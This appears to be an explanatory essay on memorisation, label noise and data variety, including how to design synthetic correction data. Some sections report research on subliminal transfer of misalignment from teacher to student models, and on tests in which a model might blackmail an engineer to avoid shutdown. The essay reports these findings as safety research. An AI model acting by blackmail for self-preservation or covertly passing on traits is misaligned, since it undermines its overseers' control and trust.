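The random labels differed from image to image, but each image kept the same label throughout training. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues point out that this is why the networks could fit the labels after several passes through the data. If the researchers had drawn new labels for every pass, the gradients for each image would, on average, have pushed the network towards giving every label equal probability, and there would have been nothing to memorise. A stray correction in a tutor's note is like a fixed random label because it matches nothing else in the data but is the same every time the model trains on that note.

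### Patterns first, exceptions later

The claim looks more plausible early in training. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017), Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues randomised between 20% and 80% of the labels in MNIST and CIFAR-10 and tracked accuracy on clean images that the networks hadn't trained on. Accuracy peaked before the networks had fitted most of their training labels, then fell as they memorised the random labels. Gradient coherence would explain this order.

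Arpit and colleagues also checked whether networks treat real data as a list of unrelated items. They trained 100 networks from different random starting points for one pass through the data. Nearly all the networks got certain real images right and certain others wrong. When random noise replaced the images, the differences between examples were about as large as chance would produce. The easy examples in real data presumably follow patterns that a network can learn in one pass.

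Stopping training early therefore leaves many exceptions unlearned, but not all exceptions are mistakes. *Memorization in deep learning* (2024), a survey, notes that unusual examples produce conflicting gradients just as mislabelled ones do, so networks don't learn either kind well at first. Dropout, another option, switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step. Arpit and colleagues found that it made it harder for networks to memorise random labels without reducing their best accuracy on real data.

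When some of the MNIST examples were noise, networks needed more units to reach their best accuracy on clean images. The researchers suggest that a larger network can store the noise in a way that interferes less with the real pattern. But they found no such relationship for random labels on CIFAR-10.

### How much a language model can store

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured memorisation in language models by training them on sequences of random tokens. Because random tokens have no pattern, a model can only predict them well by memorising them. If each token is one of $V$ equally likely options, it takes $\log_2 V$ bits to record one without a model, and $-\log_2 p$ bits with a model that gives it a probability of $p$. The total saving is the amount the model has memorised:

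$$M = \sum_t \big(\log_2 V + \log_2 p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})\big)$$

The researchers used 2,048 possible tokens and sequences of 64 tokens, so each sequence contained 704 bits. Their models had up to 20 million parameters and stored at most about 3.6 bits per parameter, however much data they trained on. At that rate, a model with a million parameters could store about 5,000 of these sequences.

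Training length also mattered. One model, trained on datasets of different sizes, stored almost the same total amount for most of them. For the two largest datasets, it had stored only about 80% and 55% of that amount when training ended. Morris and colleagues expect that it would have stored more, approaching its limit, with more passes through the data.

On real text, models memorised individual passages until the dataset approached their capacity. As the dataset grew further, they memorised less of each passage and became better at predicting new text. Given the start of a training passage, models trained on very small datasets always reproduced the rest under greedy decoding, but models trained on large datasets did so no more often than for passages they had never seen.

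Whether a model stores a stray correction probably depends heavily on the stage of training. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can hold about 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues mention a model of that size whose training text took up about 7 terabytes, roughly 2,000 times as much, so it can't have memorised more than a small part of that text. A finetuning set is far smaller. If 10,000 notes each give a random two-digit answer, recording all the answers takes about 66,000 bits, the capacity of fewer than 20,000 parameters. A stray correction is therefore more likely to be lost in pretraining than in a finetuning run that repeats it many times. Text that appears often in pretraining could be an exception, since Morris and colleagues removed duplicates from their data.

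### A race between two solutions

A model with room to memorise won't necessarily do so first. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained small language models on division with numbers that wrap round at a prime, much like the arithmetic in Ye and colleagues' problems. They trained the models on half of the possible divisions and tested them on the other half. They measured how many passes through the data a model needed to reach 99% accuracy on the unseen divisions, and how many it needed to memorise an equally large table of random answers.

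Memorisation time depended mainly on $f$, the share of a model's capacity that the table would fill:

$$T_{\text{mem}} \approx 12.1\,e^{11.1f}$$

Models took about 37 passes to memorise a table that filled 10% of their capacity, and about 3,100 to memorise one that filled half. Larger models therefore memorised the same table much faster.

On the division task, the smallest models learned neither the training answers nor the rule. Somewhat larger ones learned the rule straight away, even when they had enough capacity to memorise the answers, because memorising would have taken longer. The largest models memorised the answers first and learned the rule later, a delay called grokking. This delay began at roughly the model size where memorising became faster than learning the rule.

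This complicates Morris and colleagues' finding that models memorise text until they are nearly full. Division has a compact rule, which may be why a model can find it before running out of space. Song and Ye's models also stored only about 0.8 bits per parameter, so 3.6 bits per parameter isn't a universal constant. Both studies still imply that a larger model has more room to store stray corrections.

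### When memorising one example pays off

Some varied material is worth storing. Suppose only one of the tutor's notes adds times on a clock: 1:50 + 0:20 = 2:10. The rule for ordinary addition would give 1:70, and no other note indicates the right answer. If similar questions come up later, a model that treated this note as noise will get them wrong.

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, turned this idea into a theory. He defines how far a training method memorises an example as the difference that including it makes to the chance of getting that same example right:

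$$\text{mem}_i = \Pr[\text{right on } i \mid \text{trained with } i] - \Pr[\text{right on } i \mid \text{trained without } i]$$

An ordinary carrying sum scores near 0, because the model can already learn the answer from the other notes. The clock sum scores near 1 if the model learns it.

Feldman assumes that data has a long tail, with a few common types of example and many rare ones. Some types will then appear exactly once in any sample. Learning some of these improves accuracy because they are common enough to come up again, while others are so rare that learning them is almost useless. A learner can't tell the two kinds apart from a single example, so it has to memorise both to get close to the best possible accuracy.

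He gives an example with 50,000 types and 50,000 training examples, where the second most common type is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the examples are the only one of their type. A learner that failed to memorise them would have an error rate about 7 percentage points higher than the best possible learner's. With ten equally common classes, the best possible learner's error rate would be about 15%.

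The same reasoning applies to some mislabelled examples. If a label is more likely to be right than any alternative, and nothing else in the data bears on it, a learner should memorise it despite the risk that it is wrong. But when the data contains many similar examples, the learner can infer the right answer from them, and memorising an error can do harm. This applies to a stray 84 for 38 + 47, since dozens of other notes involve similar sums.

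### Removing the images that networks memorised

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on images. They trained 4,000 networks, each on a random 70% of CIFAR-100, a collection of images in 100 classes. For each training image, they compared the accuracy of networks that had seen it with that of networks that hadn't, both on that image and on every test image. This avoided retraining a network without each example in turn, which would have taken millions of runs.

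The researchers found 1,015 pairs of images in which memorising a training image clearly helped networks classify a test image of the same class. The pairs covered 888 test images, 774 of which depended on just one training image. They then removed the training images in these pairs, at most about 2% of the collection, and trained new networks.

| Test images | Full training set | Without the memorised images in these pairs |
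|---|---|---|
| All | 76.1% | 73.5% |
| The 888 affected images | 72.1% | 45.4% |

Almost all of the loss came from the affected images, as the theory predicts. Part of the effect is an artefact, because the strongest links were nearly always between photographs that were near-duplicates or from the same series. But more than 80% of the links were weaker, and these usually joined similar-looking images from different sources.

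The memorised images included mislabelled and ambiguous ones as well as rare but useful ones. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) says that memorising errors may reduce performance when there are many. But according to *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorisation, the two kinds of image are statistically indistinguishable during training, so a developer who suppresses memorisation to remove stray corrections risks losing the clock sum too.

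### What noisy labels do inside a network

Memorised errors might distort everything a network has learned, or only its final answers. *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* (Umar, Nando Tezoh and colleagues, 2025) compares the internal states of networks trained on clean labels with those of networks trained on partly random labels. For each test image, the researchers found the image with the most similar internal state in one network, then checked how close the same two images were in the other. If images that are close in one network are also close in the other, the two networks organise images in much the same way.

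In small networks, moderate noise made the internal states slightly more informative. In very large ones, the last hidden layer was almost the same with or without noise, and most of the damage appeared in the scores the network calculates from that layer to choose its answer. This suggests that a network can memorise wrong labels while keeping a useful description of its inputs.

But very wide networks can solve such tasks even if their hidden layers keep their random starting weights, and the researchers think their largest networks came to resemble networks of this kind. The noise may have done little damage to the hidden layers partly because training didn't have to change them much. Training on completely random labels did affect the hidden layers, making their features less useful for classifying digits than features from random weights.

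*What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) found that training on random labels first could either help or hurt later learning. The harm came from later layers becoming too specialised, which fits Umar and colleagues' finding that noise does most of its damage near the output.

Feldman and Zhang's work suggests that memorisation happens in earlier layers. They took a network trained on all of CIFAR-100, froze everything except its last layer, and repeated their measurements, retraining only that layer. Just 38 images counted as memorised, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. The frozen layers had already placed the memorised images close to others with the same label. The two findings may be compatible, since Umar and colleagues compared internal states on test images, and a network could change where it places individual training images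 without changing how it arranges images it hasn't seen. Umar and colleagues also used much simpler networks and didn't test language models.

### Making a feature uninformative

Developers often add variety on purpose. In data augmentation, a program changes the training examples in ways that shouldn't affect the answer, for instance by cropping a photograph at random so that the object appears in a different place. Suppose $v$ is 1 when the object is on the right and −1 when it is on the left, and the model gives this feature a weight $w$, which starts at zero. With two classes, a label $y$ of 0 or 1, and a predicted probability $p$ that the label is 1, the slope of the loss is the average of $(p-y)v$. If position is independent of everything else in the image and both sides are equally common, then

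$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = \mathbb{E}[(p-y)\,v] = \mathbb{E}[p-y]\;\mathbb{E}[v] = 0$$

Training then doesn't push the model to use position. If position matched the label in 60% of the images, and the model started with a probability of 0.5 for each class, the slope would be −0.1 and the weight would grow.

In experiments by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, random cropping raised Inception's test accuracy from 85.8% to 89.3%, and AlexNet's from 76.1% to 79.7%. The program can draw a new crop in every pass, so the network also has less to memorise than with a fixed set of images.

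Robotics researchers use a similar method called domain randomisation. They train a robot's control program in a simulator and randomly change colours, lighting, friction and other settings between runs. No single setting then predicts the right action, and the real world may be just one more variation for the program.

Both methods work only if the changes leave the right answer unchanged. A developer can turn 38 + 47 into 47 + 38, but changing the 8 to a 9 changes the sum. The changes also have to be independent of the answer. If a developer rewords only the notes that contain mistakes, the new wording becomes a marker for mistakes.

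### One biography or five

The clearest evidence that variety helps language models comes from Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.1*. They invented 100,000 people and wrote a six-sentence biography for each, giving facts such as date of birth, university and employer. They pretrained a model with 124 million parameters on all the biographies, finetuned it on questions about half of the people, and tested it on the same kinds of question about the other half.

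| Biographies of each person | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One, with the facts in the same order for everyone | 9.7% |
| One, with its sentences shuffled once | 4.4% |
| Five wordings, with the facts in the same order | 41% |
| One wording, in five different orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, each in a random order | 96.6% |

When each person had a single fixed biography, the model memorised the text almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of questions about it correctly. Most of those correct answers were dates of birth, which always followed the person's name. A larger model and more than a thousand passes through the biographies didn't solve the problem.

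To find out why, the researchers trained simple classifiers to read facts from the model's internal state at different points in a biography. When the model had been trained on one biography per person, a classifier could identify the person's employer only about 2% of the time until just before the text stated it. The model had apparently linked the employer to all the preceding text, including the date of birth and university, and not to the person's name alone. When the model had been trained on five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, the classifier was almost always right as soon as the person's name had appeared.

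Every version gave the same six facts, but only the name always came before the employer. The other facts came before it only in some versions, so the name was the most reliable clue. This also partly explains why a single shuffle didn't help. Each person still had only one fixed text, so the model could memorise the employer from whatever came before it.

Rewording the biographies of some people also improved answers about others whose biographies appeared in only one form. The model seems to have learned a general way of storing facts under a person's name. Another solution was to add questions about half the people to the pretraining data, which raised accuracy on the other half to 86.6% even with one biography per person.

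Allen-Zhu and Li report that a later study by Jiang and colleagues confirmed their results on Llama-7B, which had been pretrained on ordinary text. In their own follow-up, Allen-Zhu and Li found similar results with 20 million invented people and a billion-parameter model. Their data is still much tidier than real text, because every version of a biography gives the same facts.

### Twenty-four words in the middle

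People can benefit from variety in a similar way. In a 2002 study, the psychologist Rebecca Gómez had adults listen to an invented language of three-word sentences, such as "pel wadim rud". The first word always determined the last, and there were three such pairs. According to *Impaired statistical learning of non-adjacent dependencies in adolescents with specific language impairment*, she drew the middle word from a set of 2, 6, 12 or 24. She expected that varying the middle word more would draw listeners' attention to the link between the first and last.

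| Possible middle words | Different sentences | Chance of guessing the middle word from the first | Chance of guessing the last word from the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 50% | 100% |
| 6 | 18 | 17% | 100% |
| 12 | 36 | 8% | 100% |
| 24 | 72 | 4% | 100% |

*Sleep-Driven Computations in Speech Processing* reports that listeners learned the pairs only with 24 middle words, although the last word was equally predictable in all four languages. *Learning and generalizing non-adjacent dependencies in 18-month-olds* adds that Gómez found infants also needed a large set. With two middle words, a listener can try to memorise six whole sentences or rely on links between neighbouring words. Both are harder with 24, and the link between the first and last word stands out.

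The size of the set may matter less in other experiments. *Exploring Variation Between Artificial Grammar Learning Experiments*, a meta-analysis, found that adults generally learn links between separated words, but that the number of words in a language didn't significantly affect results. This doesn't directly contradict Gómez, because the number of words in a language isn't quite the same as the variety in one position.

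### Ignoring, memorising and learning an invariance

A model can do three things with material that varies, and a developer can test which one it has done. Suppose the tutor gives 84 as the answer to 38 + 47 in Mira's note and 85 in everyone else's.

If the model has ignored the stray correction, training on Mira's note won't have made it more likely to write 84 there. A model is most likely to ignore the correction when the dataset is far larger than the model's capacity or training is short. If the model has memorised the correction, it will write 84 in Mira's note but can still answer 85 elsewhere.

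Learning an invariance means learning that the answer stays the same when something else changes. A model that has learned this about wording will answer 85 however someone phrases the question, including in ways it hasn't seen. It needs variation in its training data to learn which parts of the text don't matter, so this is different from ignoring the wording, though the two can look the same from the outside. Allen-Zhu and Li's model did better with five biographies per person than with one. If it had ignored wording and order, it would have done equally well with either.

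A model can learn from varied examples to ignore what changes, but only if something else stays the same. Corrections that reword the same answer keep the answer fixed, but corrections that give different answers, such as 84, 85 and 95, don't.

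## How should synthetic training data be built?

A developer who orders synthetic corrections can decide what stays the same across them and what varies, which is mostly left to chance in notes from real tutors. But a single teacher model often writes the whole dataset, and it brings consistent habits that nobody chose. It might start every correction with "Great effort!" or misread the same type of word problem each time. These habits are among the most consistent patterns in the data, whereas each human tutor's habits would appear only occasionally in notes from a thousand tutors.

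A developer can search for "Great effort!" and delete it. Other habits leave no trace that a reader would notice.

### Owls in lists of numbers

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) summarises the main experiment. Cloud's team used a system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, to tell a teacher model that it loved owls. The teacher then wrote lists of numbers, and the team discarded any output that mentioned the trait. A student model trained on the lists without the system prompt chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than the baseline. A teacher finetuned to be broadly misaligned passed on its misalignment in the same way, even after the team removed numbers with negative associations.

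Gradient coherence offers an explanation. According to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), the system prompt shifts the teacher's internal state in one direction, much as activation steering does, and the student learns a similar shift. The gradients from a cat-loving teacher's numbers have a small but consistent component along that direction, so one list has almost no effect on the student's taste in animals, but the effects of thousands of lists add up. Removing the direction from the teacher's internal state while it wrote the numbers eliminated nearly all of the effect. Undoing the shift in a trained student removed more than half of it, so the explanation is incomplete.

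Cloud and colleagues found the effect only when the teacher and student had the same base model, meaning the same starting parameters. Blank and colleagues think this is because different models represent the same concept differently. In their tests, a direction taken from one model helped that model predict its own numbers, but a direction taken from a second model made the second model worse at predicting the first model's numbers. However, *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that traits can pass between different models when the prompts cover a wide range of subjects, though in those cases the text may contain faint clues to the trait.

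The signal is also unevenly spread across tokens. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes earlier work in which masking a small set of tokens mostly removed the effect. These were the tokens where teachers with different traits would have made different choices. A developer would probably need to suspect a particular trait before being able to find them.

### More data from the same teacher

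Researchers disagree about how easily subliminal learning happens. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it disappeared when they trained all of a student model's parameters instead of using low-rank adaptation. The effect also depended on context. One student of a teacher model that favored wolves named the wolf in 50% of its answers with the system prompt used in its training, but in only 13% with no system prompt.

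Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, dispute the first result. They trained student models on 25,800 lists from a teacher model with a preference for cats, and tuned the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, separately for each method. A fully finetuned student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time, while a student with the smallest possible LoRA adapter did so 87% of the time. With 500,000 lists, however, full finetuning also transferred the preference strongly. The researchers chose the learning rates that transferred the preference most strongly, so the figures may overstate how strongly it usually transfers.

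Repeating a small dataset had less effect than adding new examples. After 40 passes through 10,000 lists, students with larger adapters still showed less of the preference than students that had made two passes through 25,800. Feng and colleagues suggest that a student can memorise each list in a small set, but that with many different lists it is simpler to learn whatever produced them. The same reasoning explains why variety helps a student learn a fact or a rule. A developer who asks one teacher for more varied examples may therefore also pass on more of the teacher's hidden habits to the student.

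To test this with paraphrasing, Gisler and colleagues had GPT-4.1 nano reword 1,000 sentences many times while a system prompt told it to love a certain animal. They removed paraphrases that changed the meaning, then trained another copy of the model on 10,000 of the rest. The table shows how much more often this copy named the animal than one trained on paraphrases written without the system prompt.

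| Animal | Sentences about other things | Sentences that insult the animal |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | +19.1 points | +18.1 points |
| Eagle | +11.1 points | +12.8 points |
| Owl | +3.6 points (not significant) | – |
| Elephant | +2.6 points | – |
| Wolf | +2.1 points | – |

Students learned to prefer dolphins from sentences that described dolphins as vicious. The insults themselves had little effect, since paraphrases from the neutral teacher didn't make students like dolphins any less. The transfer was strong for only two of the five animals, and a task that put more pressure on the students' opinions might have blocked it.

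Nobody knows how far these results extend to the habits that matter in a set of corrections, because most of the experiments use simple preferences. In one exception, *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student got better at counting letters after training on a more capable teacher's answers to ordinary instructions. The student may also learn a somewhat different trait from the teacher's. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) found that students sometimes develop preferences similar but not identical to the teacher's.

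The obvious precaution is to choose a teacher with a different base model from the student's, but this may produce a weaker student. *Polyglot Teachers* (2026), a comparison of teachers for multilingual data, found that Gemma, Qwen and OLMo teachers were each among the two best for students of their own family. Models in one family don't always share a base model, so a developer may be able to get some of this benefit with less risk by choosing a teacher from the student's family that has a different base model. Gisler and colleagues suggest testing the teacher itself for unwanted traits, which doesn't depend on finding them in the text it generates.

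### Errors that two models share

Ordinary errors are easier to look for, and many developers have a second model check the first model's work. Khan and Misri used the same model as writer and checker in their blind check, which kept a row only if a second pass guessed the intended answer.

Suppose a teacher writes 1,000 rows with ten possible answers each, and 100 have the wrong label. Of those, 50 come from a misunderstanding that the checker always repeats, and the other 50 are random slips. The checker also makes random slips of its own on 5% of the 950 rows unaffected by the misunderstanding.

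| Rows | Before the check | After the check |
|---|---|---|
| Right label | 900 | 855 |
| Wrong, random slip | 50 | Fewer than 1 |
| Wrong, shared misunderstanding | 50 | 50 |

The check reduces the error rate from 10% to about 5.5%, but almost all the remaining errors are systematic, and systematic errors do more damage each. The two passes also agree on every surviving row, so their agreement can't show how many of those rows are wrong.

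A checker from another model family would help if it had different misunderstandings. If it shared only 20 of the 50, about 2.3% of the surviving rows would be wrong. But models from different families learn from much of the same public text, so some overlap is likely. The errors may also cluster, so a low average can hide a topic with much worse labels. When Khan and Misri had a model from another family label their test items, it disagreed with 5.6% of the labels on support topics and 0.9% of those on customers' sentiment.

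### What several teachers can do

Mixing teachers should dilute the habits they don't share. Suppose one teacher in five always misreads a certain type of word problem and gives the same wrong answer. If the developer assigns problems to teachers at random, 20% of the answers to that type are wrong, and a student that uses greedy decoding will get those problems right. If three of the five teachers misread it the same way, 60% of the answers are wrong and mixing doesn't help.

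Assigning prompts to teachers at random is important for making their errors cancel. *Find Your Optimal Teacher* (2025) describes a method that instead sends each prompt to the teacher predicted to suit the student best, based on how good the answer would be and how easily the student could learn from it. This could improve the answers, but it isn't meant to make errors cancel. If the method sent every problem of one type to a teacher that misreads them, all the answers to that type would be wrong.

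The same arithmetic applies to hidden traits. If five teachers write equal shares of the data and their habits push the student in unrelated directions, each habit pushes a fifth as hard as it would if its teacher had written all the data. Their combined push is about 45% as strong as one teacher's would be ($1/\sqrt{5}$). This is an inference from how vectors add, and it assumes that the habits are in fact unrelated. A fifth of a large dataset may still be enough to transmit a trait.

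### Refusing with and without a reason

Training data can fail by holding too much constant, but even data that holds the right thing constant can leave it unclear what the student model should learn. The best evidence on this comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, wanted to stop Claude from misbehaving in fictional tests. The tests give Claude a goal and a tempting, unethical way to reach it, such as blackmailing an engineer who plans to shut it down. They generated thousands of similar scenarios, kept only the responses in which the model resisted the temptation, and finetuned Claude Sonnet 4 on them. In a second version, they generated the responses with added system prompt instructions, such as to be open about its uncertainty and to oppose deception, and removed them before training. The model explained the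 ethical reasons more often in these responses. The table gives the average rate of misbehaviour over three tests.

| Training data | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, good behaviour | About 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, good behaviour with more reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, more examples | About 85 million | About 1% |
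| Advice to users with ethical problems | 3 million | About the same as the row above |

The 15% in the second row is a poor result for such consistent data. The model behaved well in every example, in scenarios much like those in the test. But many rules fit those examples, just as "add an extra ten every time" fits a set of sums that all need a carry. An explanation eliminates some of these rules.

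The last row is more surprising because the advice data is much less like the test. In the advice data, a user faces the ethical problem and the model only gives advice, whereas in the test the model has to act. The advice-trained model also did better than the others on a broader test of misbehaviour. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, on the scenarios similar to the test. It almost never resorted to blackmail, but it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which hadn't been trained on those scenarios.

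The reasons may not explain the difference, because several things changed at once. The extra instructions probably altered the tone, length and quality of the responses as well as the reasoning. The advice data covered different subjects, and its responses went through a different process. In the last step, Claude compared each response with the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave, and rewrote it to fit better. Without this step, misbehaviour rose to 19%. That comparison is easier to interpret because only one step changed, but a rewrite can improve the advice itself as well as the explanation.

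Kutasov and colleagues also tested variety using reinforcement learning. Most of their original environments contained a harmful request with little or no system prompt. They added more varied system prompts and descriptions of software tools that the model never needed, but left the user's request unchanged. Training on a mixture of old and new environments reduced misbehaviour faster, though they describe the effect as small but significant. They added the prompts and tools together, so the contribution of each is unknown.

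### Two reasons for liking cream cheese

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), also working with Anthropic, ran a better-controlled test of reasons in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They wrote two model specs, which are documents that describe how a model should behave. Both specs recommended the same preferences in cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie, but one justified them by affordability and the other by a liking for American culture.

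One copy of Llama-3.1-8B was trained on synthetic documents about the first spec, and another on documents about the second. Both were then finetuned on the same conversations about cheese. Afterward, the first model preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on political questions. The finetuning data was identical, so the difference must come from the documents.

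The researchers then used the method to reduce the kind of misbehaviour Kutasov and colleagues studied. They compared the method with finetuning on good conversations that included written-out reasoning.

| Model | Before training | Conversations with reasoning | Spec documents, then conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

The documents added 41 million tokens, so the models in the last column also trained on more text. With up to 80,000 conversations, Qwen3-32B got close to zero without the documents, as long as the conversations included reasoning. Explaining the spec first may therefore matter most when good examples are scarce.

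Another experiment compared explaining rules with making them more detailed. It used three specs with the same five rules. The first gave only the rules, the second also explained the values behind them, and the third broke them into many smaller rules and was as long as the second. Explanations and smaller rules both reduced misbehaviour, but explanations were better at preventing a model from reinterpreting its safety rules to justify something harmful. In Qwen2.5-32B, the rate of this fault fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with smaller rules.

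Both sets of results come from a developer testing its own methods, and both concern ethical conduct. Including reasons in the training data may help less with arithmetic, where a program can generate enough examples to rule out a wrong rule.

### A thousand corrections of one mistake

Suppose a developer wants 1,000 texts in which a tutor corrects a pupil who forgot to carry. In every text, the corrected answer should be right, and the tutor should give the same reason, that the units add up to ten or more, so a 1 goes to the tens. Corrections of other mistakes, such as misread numbers, belong in a separate set.

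Everything else can vary:

| Feature | Options |
|---|---|
| Setting | Ten, such as a margin note, a forum reply or a chat with a tutor |
| Form of the mistake | Five, such as digits on a line, columns, words, prices or distances |
| Length of the correction | One sentence or a full solution |
| Position of the correction | Straight after the mistake or at the end of the pupil's work |

This gives 200 combinations. Five teachers each write one correction for every combination, in their own words and with different sums, for a total of 1,000 corrections. Because every teacher covers every combination, no setting is associated with a particular length, position or teacher's style.

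The developer also needs texts without a mistake, because a student model that sees only wrong pupils can learn to correct everybody. The same five teachers write another 1,000 texts in which the pupil is right and the tutor confirms the answer, using the same 200 combinations of setting, form, length and position. Only half of these sums need a carry, so adding an extra ten every time no longer fits the data.

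Loss masking should cover the pupil's wrong answer and any later work that builds on it. Without masking, the model trains on 1,000 sums in which the pupil forgets to carry and 500 in which they carry correctly. A model that reproduced those proportions would itself forget to carry in two-thirds of such sums.

Some of these choices have more evidence behind them than others.

| Choice | Tested or inferred | Evidence |
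|---|---|---|
| Give the reason with the answer | Tested for ethical conduct, inferred for arithmetic | Kutasov and colleagues, Li and colleagues |
| Vary the wording | Tested for facts | Invented biographies |
| Vary the setting | Tested, small effect | Kutasov and colleagues |
| Vary length, position and form | Inferred | Experiments on shortcuts |
| Add sums that need no carry | Inferred | Experiments on shortcuts |
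| Add texts without a mistake | Inferred | Clean examples beside marked errors |
| Mask the mistake | Tested, mixed results | Retry data |
| Use several teachers on the same combinations | Inferred | Independent errors cancel |

### What to count before training

The first thing to count is the most common type of wrong answer. A program can recalculate all 1,000 corrected sums. Suppose 60 are wrong, and 45 of those are exactly what a pupil would get by forgetting to carry. Almost every sum appears only once, so counting identical wrong answers would miss this pattern. The program has to apply the mistaken rule to each sum and count how many of the wrong answers match.

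In this example, the most common error makes up $s = 0.75$ of all errors, so by the earlier formula the right answer remains more common than that error until about 57% of the corrections are wrong. The actual error rate, 6%, is far below that limit. But the 45 matching errors push the student towards the mistake that the data is meant to correct, so they should be removed first. Counting them by teacher is also useful. If 40 of them come from one teacher, that teacher has made the student's mistake in a fifth of its corrections.

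The second check is how far the corrections agree. If a share $q_k$ of them give reason $k$, the chance that two corrections picked at random give the same reason is

$$A = \sum_k q_k^2$$

Suppose 820 corrections mention the carry, 120 say that the pupil copied a number wrongly, and 60 say that the pupil added the wrong column. Then $A$ is about 0.69. Rewriting the last two groups to mention the carry would raise it to 1. The developer can calculate the same number for the opening words of the corrections, where it should be low. If 400 corrections start with "Not quite" and the other 600 all start differently, it is about 0.16. A single score for the whole text would combine the two, so it could look acceptable even if the explanations varied too much and the openings too little.

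Finally, the developer should look for features that appear only or mostly beside corrections. Those that come before the correction matter most, because the student can use them to predict whether one follows. If a pupil called Mira appears in 90 texts with a mistake and 10 without, her name alone predicts a mistake 90% of the time. A simple classifier can search for many such clues at once. It should be given only the text before the tutor's reply, with the numbers blanked out, and trained to predict whether the tutor will correct the pupil. Half the texts contain corrections, so its accuracy on new texts should be close to 50%. If it reaches 80%, the student could use the same clues instead of checking the sum.

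None of these checks would find a subliminal trait. To look for one, the developer can train a small trial student, ask it questions unrelated to arithmetic, and compare its answers with those of a student trained on another teacher's texts. The trial should use the same training method as the final run, because Feng and colleagues found that the same data can transmit a trait under one method but not another. The developer can also test the trial student on a setting and a form of the mistake that they left out of its training data.

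### What variety costs

Each time the teacher rewrites a correction, it may change the content. Gisler and colleagues kept only paraphrases that a judge model rated as highly faithful, and a second judge still rejected about 2% of them. At that rate, 20 of 1,000 corrections would have drifted from the original. If the teacher works in three rounds, each time rewriting the previous round's output and altering 2% of it, the number rises to about 59. Writing every version from the same checked original is safer.

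Variety can also lower quality. A teacher model asked to explain carrying in a forum post about train fares may write something strained or vague. *Polyglot Teachers* found that prompt variety, response fluency and response length together accounted for most of the differences in data quality between teachers, so variety that makes the text less fluent may not be worthwhile. The rewriting step in the advice data suggests that spending effort on each response helps, but it doesn't show how to divide a fixed budget between better responses and more varied ones.

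The third drawback is that each setting is repeated less often. With ten settings, each one contains 100 corrections. With 100 settings, each contains only ten, and a student may memorise so few examples separately. Rare details can also become markers by accident. If the developer scatters names at random, a name that appears in four texts has a one in eight chance of appearing only with mistakes or only without them, so about 12 of 100 such names would perfectly predict whether the pupil was wrong. The developer can prevent this by using each name equally often in texts with and without mistakes, and the same applies to any other detail added for variety.
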